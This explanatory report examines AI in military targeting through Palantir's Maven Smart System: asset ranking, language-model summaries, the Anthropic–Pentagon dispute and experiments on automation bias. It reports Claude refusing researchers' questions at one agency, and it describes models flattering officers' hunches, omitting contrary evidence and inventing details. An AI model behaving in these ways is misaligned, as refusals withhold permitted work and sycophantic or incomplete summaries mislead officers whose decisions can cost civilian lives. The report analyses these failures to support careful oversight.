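Software can plan observation when someone asks for it. One DASH 3 problem, for example, was to gather intelligence on an unexplained electromagnetic signal. MASH's first tool recommended possible actions against a target, so it would be the natural place to include observation. Each later tool builds on the list it receives, so the third cannot add observation if the first leaves it out.

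The software can score waiting like any other option. Suppose the staff is 80% sure that a building is a command post, values its destruction at 10, and counts a mistaken strike on a civilian building as a loss of 30. Striking now, with a weapon certain to destroy the building, is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. An hour of observation would settle what the building is, but a real command post has a 20% chance of moving out in that time. Watching first is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, since the staff would strike only if it confirmed the command post and the post was still there. Leaving the building alone is worth 0, so the software would rank watching for an hour first, striking now second, and not striking last.

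If the target were a mobile launcher with a 90% chance of leaving within the hour, watching would be worth only 0.8 and striking now would rank first. The calculation is therefore not inherently biased toward delay. But someone must assign a number to the harm of a mistaken strike, and many officers would reasonably object to that. If they do, the screen could list "watch for an hour" without a score, along with the name of the surveillance drone that the filter removed.

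### From approval to the weapon

The ranking matters even more if software also carries out the choice. According to a report by Rozouvan in the defence publication Janes, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, armed forces can automate parts of the company's platform so that, once a person has approved a target, the software links the sensor to the weapon's firing circuit. A company representative described one such automated strike as one "that works", although in that example a pilot still had to release the missile. Janes also understands that some European armed forces are further ahead than others in automating this connection.

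The published part of the report doesn't make clear whether the person approves both a target and a specific weapon, or only the target. In the invented example, an officer who approved the building, the helicopter and its missile would have accepted two expected civilian deaths. If the officer had approved only the building, the weights would have determined whether the expected number was one, two or four.

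## What language models add, and where they mislead

An officer who wants to know more about a target can open its record and read the attachments, or can type a question for a large language model to answer. The model can also summarise documents and draft plans, using the detections, records and rankings that other parts of the platform have produced. According to Newsmax, this let a far wider range of people use Maven, because they could make requests in ordinary language. This gives them more discretion, since someone who cannot write a database query can still look for evidence. But the model provides an account of the evidence, and a busy officer may never open the evidence itself.

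### One question, step by step

Suppose the officer who has to approve the suspected command post as a target types, "What do we know about this building, and what are my options?" The exact setup of MSS is not public, but similar tools generally work as follows.

The software first adds instructions that a developer or administrator wrote in advance and that the officer doesn't see. They might limit the answer to 200 words and require the recommendation at the top.

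The model then turns the question into searches. One might be a structured query for every record from the past 30 days within 200 metres of the building. Another might search the reports by meaning. The software has already converted each passage of each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and retrieves the closest passages, perhaps the top ten.

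The search should return only records that the officer is cleared to see. If he lacks clearance for an intercepted radio call, the model writes its answer without that call. A colleague with clearance could type the same question and get a more confident answer. The software may not be able to display a warning that something is missing, because the existence of an intercept can be secret.

For some parts of the question, the model calls a tool. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as "rank available assets against this target", and the platform passes the request to the pairing algorithm. The ranking comes back as text, which the model works into its answer. The officer may then read that "the helicopter is the best available option" without seeing a table of the other two options or the weights that put the helicopter first.

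Finally, the model writes the answer one small piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. The retrieved records make accurate sentences more likely, but nothing in this step checks that a sentence is true.

The officer could also ask for a draft course of action, with a unit, a time and a route. Some models can carry out a series of tasks on their own, but Scientific American reported that the Pentagon was not using Claude, the model then in MSS, in that way.

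### The tools in MSS

Palantir connects MSS to language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes three AIP tools and a separate feature for sharing intelligence with allies. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tool | Documented function | What an operator might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Threads | Tasks and one-off analyses using documents that users upload | Upload 40 reports on a town and ask which ones mention the building |
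| Maven Agent Studio | Interactive assistants with an organisation's own information and tools | Ask an assistant about a target and have it request a ranking of assets |
| Maven Logic | Building, testing and releasing functions that use language models, without writing code | Create a function that shortens every incoming report to two lines |
| Machine-Assisted Disclosure | Tracking disclosure policy, processing requests and sending releasable products to partners, with a policy library that uses a language model | Ask whether an ally may receive a photograph |

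Maven Logic could affect people who never type a question. If somebody builds the function in the table, every analyst in the headquarters will read two-line versions of reports, perhaps without knowing that a language model wrote them. Machine-Assisted Disclosure could also affect operators in another country. If a wrong answer from the policy library leads a targeteer to withhold a report that casts doubt on a target, the ally's staff will see a stronger case than the American staff does.

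None of these descriptions establishes that MSS drafts strike plans in real operations, and the other evidence for that is less direct. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections over time. CSIS describes a March 2026 blog post in which Palantir gave an example of an AIP agent using detections from drone sensors to recommend possible next steps. The company's 2023 demonstration came closest to showing a system that drafts strike plans, because its assistant proposed courses of action, but the features it showed were only planned.

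TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report that relays the BBC's interviews with people familiar with MSS, says that Claude and other language models received data from the system and helped to identify potential targets. The technology also helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors. A senior officer with little time may rely on that page alone.

### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

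The best-known claim about language models in MSS is that they raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. It comes from Manson's reporting, and the accounts of it differ in what they count:

- CSIS attributes to an anonymous NGA official in her book a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.
- GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the figures as targets that the system could "process" in a day.
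- Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarises a *WIRED* excerpt from the book, credits NGA officials and describes the figures as targets hit.

A target that staff examine and reject counts as processed but not as struck. The 5,000 figure is more plausible as a capacity for processing targets than as a number of strikes, given the pace of American strikes on Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsmax, and were striking 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to CSIS. The figure also comes from an agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models and has an interest in the program's success.

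Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan and now take one person four hours. He was speaking as a supplier, and he was counting planned strikes, which is a third measure.

A language model could make an analyst five times faster without reducing the time she spends on judgement. Suppose she spends 50 minutes reading reports and writing up a target, then 10 minutes deciding whether the case is good enough. If a model cuts the first part to 2 minutes, the total falls from 60 minutes to 12. But if she had read the reports herself, she would have come across the one that described the target building as a council office, and she now depends on the model's output to include it.

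Readers could better judge operators' discretion from the figure if NGA also published how many of the 5,000 targets people rejected. Operators would have more choice than before if staff used the extra capacity to examine five times as many candidates and approve only the best, but if they approved nearly all of them, the software would mainly have produced more strikes.

### How answers mislead

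According to GZERO Media's summary of an interview with Manson, the US military knows that AI is prone to sycophancy (agreeing with the user), escalation, bias and hallucination (inventing details), and does not yet have sufficient fixes for any of them. CSIS gives no error rates for the language tools in MSS, so the examples below use invented rates to show how each failure would affect a choice, not how common it is.

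#### A missing objection

Batir told SpaceNews that analysts have to meet commanders' demand for information while streamlining their work, and that one way to help was "to compress the information". He was then experimenting with open-source language models and reported very positive results. Compression is useful because it leaves information out, so it matters which information is omitted.

Suppose 40 reports mention a suspected command post, and one of them identifies it as a council office. A 200-word summary that gave every report equal space would spend five words on that one. A good analyst would give it far more, because it is the report most likely to change the decision. A model might do so too, especially if its instructions require it to list evidence that the building is not a command post. Without that instruction, it might write "multiple sources indicate a command post",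 which accurately summarizes the other 39 reports but gives the officer no reason to ask whether any report disagrees.

The search can also leave out contrary evidence before the model starts writing. If the officer asks about "the command post", a search by meaning favours passages about command posts. A report about council staff and an armed guard may rank fifteenth in a search that returns ten results, so the model never receives it. A second search for evidence that the building is something else would help, as would a line stating how many reports the search found and how many the model used.

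#### An invented detail

A language model can write that "a second intercept on Tuesday confirmed military radio traffic" when the record contains only one intercept. The false sentence has the same tone and grammar as the accurate ones around it. It also usually has no confidence score, whereas a computer-vision model gives each label a score, however poorly calibrated.

Small error rates add up over a long briefing. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence briefing has a 55% chance of having no mistakes. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as a wrong street name in a passage about traffic. An invented second intercept is more serious, because the officer may treat it as independent confirmation of the first.

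#### Wording that favours one answer

"The building is probably a command post" and "no source has seen who works in the building" can both be accurate summaries of the same file. The first is likely to make an officer think about weapons, and the second about surveillance. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support systems may undermine careful judgement through such framing effects. Their paper is conceptual and does not test any model, but it cites research on how people choose going back to Tversky and Kahneman (1981).

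Words for probability cause particular trouble. A model might use "likely" both for a building with a 59% chance of being a command post and for one with a 90% chance, and the officer could not tell the two apart. Headquarters could reduce this problem by giving such words set meanings or requiring a number beside them.

Escalation, also on GZERO Media's list, would affect which options appear in a draft plan. A model that leans towards forceful action might offer three ways to strike the building and none to watch it. The officer would get a well-written list of options that leaves out surveillance, as a pairing tool's ranking does.

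#### Agreement with the user's hunch

An officer who suspects that a building is a command post may ask, "Doesn't the radio traffic confirm that this is a command post?" The question reveals the answer he expects, and a sycophantic model tends to give that answer with supporting detail.

A language model's agreement with an officer's hunch is evidence that he is right only if the model would have been less likely to agree had he been wrong. Suppose the officer is 50% sure. If a colleague who agrees with 90% of his correct hunches and 30% of his wrong ones agrees with this one, the probability that he is right rises to 75%. If a model that agrees with 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones agrees, it rises only to 54%. An officer who gives the model's agreement the same weight as his colleague's will be 75% sure when the evidence supports only 54%.

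An officer can partly remedy this by wording his questions carefully. Asking "What is this building?" reveals less about the answer he expects than asking "Is this a command post?", and he can request the contrary evidence he needs by asking "What is the best evidence that this is not a command post?" But training officers to ask neutral questions works only if they type the questions themselves, and an assistant set up by someone else may already contain a leading question.

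#### A different plan on each run

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Each choice affects the text that follows, so once the model has written "The recommended strike", it is unlikely to go on to recommend surveillance.

Suppose a language model is given the same question many times and recommends a strike in 60% of runs, another hour of observation in 30% and asking for a ground report in 10%. Two officers who each asked that question once would get the same recommendation only 46% of the time. Each would see one confidently worded plan, with no sign that another run might have produced a different one.

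Repeated runs can also be useful. An officer who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing the observation plan at least once, whereas a single run might not have shown it. But someone can also keep asking until the software produces the plan he wants, then attach it to the file as the software's recommendation. Even if that plan comes up in only 10% of runs, asking ten times gives him a 65% chance of getting it. A log of every run, including the discarded ones, would expose this practice.

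Engineers can reduce the variation by making the software always pick the most probable next piece of text. In this example, the model might then recommend a strike every time, even if it were the wrong choice, and the officer would no longer see that observation was a close alternative.

### What links to the source records can fix

A common safeguard is to link each statement in an answer to the record behind it, so that the operator can open that record. MSS is well suited to this because it already keeps targets, reports and images as linked objects.

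Links from a summary to its source records work best against invented claims. Software can check automatically whether a cited record exists, and an officer can catch an invented "second intercept" by clicking on it and finding no record. Links also let the officer see a report's date and origin, which a summary may leave out.

A link is less helpful when the record exists but does not support the sentence. The model might cite a real intercept for the claim that officers meet in the building, when the intercept shows only that somebody used a radio nearby. Only a person who reads the intercept, or a second program that compares it with the claim, can detect the error. The link may even make the sentence look better supported than it is.

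Links also cannot reveal an omission, because there is no sentence about the council office to attach a link to. They do not correct errors in the records. For example, four links may lead to four reports that all rely on one old photograph.

Checking 30 links at a minute each takes half an hour, which cancels much of the time the model saved. If one is false, an officer who opens five at random has a 17% chance of finding it. It would make more sense to check the few statements the decision depends on, such as who uses the building and when somebody last saw them there. The officer also needs clearance for the records, and the links have to stay in the text when a colleague copies it into a one-page report or a PowerPoint slide.

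Another AI program could do some of the checking. According to Clubic, Palantir says it has added AI agents to check one step of the targeting process that the company doesn't manage. An agent that searches only for contrary evidence could be valuable, but if it uses the same model and search that produced the original answer, it may miss the same evidence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

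MSS depends on language models from other companies. Until 2026 the model was Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS writes that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings.

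The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, which restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with wording that allowed "any lawful use". It argued that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), but Anthropic refused the change.

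The disputed terms didn't cover the typical use of MSS, in which an analyst asks about a target and a person approves the strike. Hendrix's interview with Manson in April 2026 confirms that US forces were using Claude in MSS during the war with Iran, while the dispute continued.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to TVN24, the BBC describes this label as usually meant for companies from hostile states. President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The determination relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

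Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation and not a response to a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). It lost the second on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

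The courts could reach opposite results partly because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it. The Washington appeals court did not require hostile intent. It also found that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's public statements. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers that finding inconsistent with the California ruling.

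Part of the government's evidence concerned Claude's behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The fear is reasonable when staff have only minutes to act. But a refusal threatens the operator's discretion less than an omission does, because the operator can see a refusal and turn to another source.

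On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request still appeared undecided at the start of December. The California ruling stands, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the other law.

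The Pentagon has replaced Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the overall transition was complete. The BBC's sources said that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the week before it confirmed that it had stopped. Michael's account and the BBC's could both be true if the late use was outside MSS. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports a spokesperson's confirmation that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Sankar said in an October television interview that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that customers can run the models independently.

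### When the model changes but the screen does not

An analyst who opened MSS in February and again in October may have seen the same map, board and question box, even though the answers in October came from a different model with different training and probably different faults.

For a time, the model an analyst used may also have depended on their service branch. A Marine colonel said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in MSS (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Other American forces were still using it in the war with Iran. Two analysts on the same platform could therefore have asked different models the same question about the same building, or one of them may have had no model available.

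People who work with a tool every day learn when to distrust it. An analyst who notices that a model tends to leave out informants' reports but rarely gets a date wrong will check for missing reports and trust the dates. If the next model has the opposite weakness, she will keep checking the reports and trusting the dates, because nothing on the screen prompts her to change. At a minimum, the software should show which model and version produced each answer, so that she knows when to relearn what needs checking.

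Replacing a model also means changing the instructions and functions built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models is simple, but the magazine found that reworking everything around them is the hard part. Fine Day Radio, a weak source for this, reports that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built on Anthropic's tools, and that staff elsewhere in the Pentagon went back to Excel for some large data queries. Given the same instruction to "include significant disagreement", one model might describe the council-office report in full while another mentions only "some uncertainty", so the officer would no longer see the alternative.

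Michael has said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had his side of a dispute to defend. Speed doesn't show which model is more accurate, and neither does preference, since users might well prefer a model that agrees with them.

To compare models properly, staff would run each one on the same old cases, with known objections hidden among the reports, and count how many objections reach the summary. They would need many cases to tell the models apart. If the old model omits the objection in 2% of summaries and the new one in 6%, a test with 50 cases would produce about one omission against three, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases, the difference would be clear, at about 20 against 60. Staff would have to repeat the test for every new version. Michael wants several models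 available because the leading one changes "every month", "maybe every week", and testing could easily fall behind at that pace.

Having several models could nevertheless increase an operator's discretion. If one model labels the building a command post and another's output includes the council office, the officer can investigate the disagreement. This comparison is less useful than it seems when both models receive the same ten passages from one search, because neither output can include information found only in lower-ranked passages, so it would be better to vary the search as well. If the Pentagon can run a model independently, it can also keep one version unchanged for as long as staff need to learn its faults.

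The appeals court's reasoning applies to other developers as well as Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, but the judges accepted that the way the company trained the model could still constrain military operations. Any developer's training affects which questions a model will answer, how cautiously its answers describe evidence, and how readily they agree with the user. The officer who reads an answer had no part in decisions about training and may not know who made them.

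An operator who distrusts a new model should at least be able to work without it. One official told Vincent that he required his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly so that they would learn the skill. He was talking about GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform for general office work. In a targeting cell, the same order would put a language model's wording into every file, even when the analyst had already read the reports.

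## How recommendations change human judgement: the experiments

By the time a target reaches the approving officer, software may have labelled the object, merged the reports, ranked the weapons and drafted the summary. The officer can still disagree with any of this, but legal writers often assume that officers will defer to the software. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), for example, Anna Rosalie Greipl calls automation bias a well-documented tendency, especially in high-pressure situations such as targeting. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky objects that scholars repeat this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. A few recent experiments have tested it, with mixed results.

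### Two opposite errors

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, such as when an officer approves a strike on a council office because the software labelled it a command post. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as when an analyst overlooks a launcher because the software drew no box around it.

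Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) illustrates it with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew made the decision themselves and got it wrong.

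*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite problem in two 2003 accidents that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot air defence missile's tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, and the established practice of favouring automated settings made them more likely. Training crews to trust their equipment more might have helped aboard the Vincennes, but it would have been wrong for the Patriot crews.

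### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

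In what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a person answers a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that researchers can measure reliance on the advice by comparing the first answer with the last.

The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They then analysed the easier of the rounds that included AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

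| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. If the AI was wrong in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they followed its wrong advice in 20 of about 258, or 8%. The adjusted rates in the last row are similar because they come from a statistical model that covers only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

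The adjusted rates are the better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake. If a system made 100 wrong recommendations, people who behaved like the cadets would follow about 8 of them, and people who behaved like the civilians about 18.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who was already right when the AI agreed would appear to have rejected right advice. The totals suggest that the count includes many such rounds. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 "rejections" would be a rate of 89%, but these cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly and often had no reason to switch.

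Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, so their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is weak. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a better measure. It counts a participant as following the AI whenever the final answer matches the advice, and it counts rejections only in trials where the AI was right.

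The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets' answers. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. (The paper's summary statistics give a higher overall switching rate, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.) The "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, because chance determined whether either was right. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to prefer a tested system, but here the description alone changed the cadets' answers. An accreditation label on a targeting model could do the same, whether or not the model works well in the area where a unit is using it.

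The lower rate of automation bias among cadets may reflect military education, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, although they say they cannot prove it. The civilians had scored only 52% in practice, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill. The civilians also knew considerably less about AI than the cadets, and they took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. That could matter, because Horowitz and Kahn found in their full sample that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those who knew least were slightly averse to AI.

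The participants were also student cadets rather than targeteers. They volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a small course bonus, and wrong answers had no real consequences for them. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants never had to find an aircraft that the AI had missed.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.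 Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software, because the participants had military experience and the screen resembled a real one. But approving fewer of the software's strikes is a mistake only if the software was right. An officer who hesitates when many civilians may die could be showing aversion to the software or good judgement, and approval rates alone can't distinguish the two.

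The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract presents this as a benefit of explainable AI (software that shows the reasons for its output), which it says encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That may well be true, but the same result would be worrying if a wrong recommendation came with a persuasive explanation. Shereshevsky himself treats the work as a single study with clear limitations.

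An earlier simulation study published by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggested that people may sometimes give no weight to the data they receive from an AI tool, although most researchers in the field assume they give it at least some. Its researchers called for more work on when people do take such data into account.

### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference than either of the military studies did. They ran one experiment with 135 university students and another with 423 people online. In each round, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Half were marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol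 it had carried.

After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said the final decision was the participant's. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

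When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online group in 67.3%. Accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% after disagreement among the students, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the online group. The robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, because most first answers were right and it disagreed without regard to accuracy. Participants couldn't learn this because they got no feedback during the task on their own performance or the robot's.

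Deferring to the robot made some sense given what participants believed. Those in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who thinks an adviser is better informed should often defer to it, but here that belief was wrong. People who changed their answers had also started out less confident, at about 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs.

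Making the machine look human made little difference. People changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Targeting software has no face or voice, but this experiment gives little reason to think people are much more sceptical of it as a result.

Participants were less likely to reverse their initial answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice more when it would lead them to cause harm. They state that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The main difference is that the evidence disappeared after 650 milliseconds, while an analyst can usually reopen an image. The task is closer to the position of an officer who cannot see the underlying evidence, such as one who lacks clearance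 for an intercept and has only a colleague's summary.

The reversal rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' much lower 8.3%, because Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed. The West Point rate covers every round with wrong AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's wrong first answer and so gave the cadet no other answer to switch to.

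### The same accuracy with a lower evidence threshold

A recommendation can change a person's judgement even if it leaves the number of mistakes the same. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separately measures how well a person can tell targets from other objects and how much evidence the person requires before calling something a target. It uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of real targets that the person calls targets, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of other objects that the person calls targets.

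Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The first result, d', is sensitivity, which is higher when the person is better at telling targets from other objects. The second, c, is the evidence threshold, which is positive when the person requires strong evidence before saying yes and negative when weaker evidence is enough.

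Suppose an officer reviews 100 command posts and 100 other buildings. She approves 80 of the command posts and wrongly approves 20 of the other buildings. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, and her threshold is 0. Software then starts recommending targets, and her threshold falls to −0.34 while her sensitivity stays the same.

| | Command posts approved | Other buildings approved | Correct decisions | Threshold |
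|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 0 |
| With recommendations | 88 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 79% | −0.34 |

A test that measured only accuracy would show almost no change, even though the officer now wrongly approves about 50% more buildings. The lower threshold adds even more wrong approvals when targets are rare. With the same rates and only 20 command posts among 200 buildings, it would add fewer than two correct approvals and about 20 wrong ones.

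Benk and Miller tested for a shift of this kind in 290 members of the British public. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading ones. Some received recommendations written in advance by GPT-4, a language model, and selected so that 70% were right. Everyone completed ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

| What participants received | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
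|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell when "yes" was the right answer, differed significantly between the groups. Recommendations made people more inclined to say yes. This effect was largest when an explanation was added, although many designers would expect an explanation to make people more careful.

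A lower threshold isn't always worse. Participants in this study started out strict, at about 1.16, so even the largest shift would have left them stricter than neutral. If missing a theme had serious consequences, the change might have been an improvement. In targeting, a commander may have good reason to accept more false alarms when deciding which objects to photograph again than when deciding which to bomb. The danger is that the screen changes the threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

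People who received a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the training and test rounds. The group with no AI and the group with only exploration tools showed no such change, and the paper doesn't report this comparison for any other group. A check on an officer's first day with new software might therefore miss a later shift, though a session of about 35 minutes can't show what happens over months.

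Benk and Miller found that participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive but that their thresholds did not differ, and concluded that experts are as susceptible as novices. But all the participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about experienced imagery analysts.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

The Israeli experiment and the word puzzles both suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that explanations can have this effect even when the recommendation is wrong. It also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help.

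Designers of targeting screens could apply that finding. An analyst can check an explanation at a glance if it marks the antenna on a roof. The phrase "activity consistent with a headquarters" leaves her almost all the checking to do, but may still reassure her.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Accuracy fell slightly, to 48.8%, after they also saw explanations, although their confidence rose during the task. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Many could therefore have done better by following it more often, but the explanations did not help them recognise when to do so.

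*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation and found no difference in participants' confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were more confident, however, when the AI displayed high certainty.

Designers often propose showing how uncertain the software is, which should help operators decide where to spend time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier studies in which this changed how often people accepted advice but did not improve their decisions. In one, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, as intended, but did no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a score of 0.6 on a blurred image can warn an analyst that the model is unsure, but the blur also makes the image harder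 for her to interpret. In another study, hedged wording made people accept less of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

The way a display marks uncertainty also affects judgement. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a 2026 experiment, marked uncertainty at different levels in a language model's answers. Marking individual pieces of text increased agreement with the AI. Marking the relations between claims did not, but it led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A display that discourages people from opening links could do real harm on a platform such as MSS, where links to source records are a main defence against invented details.

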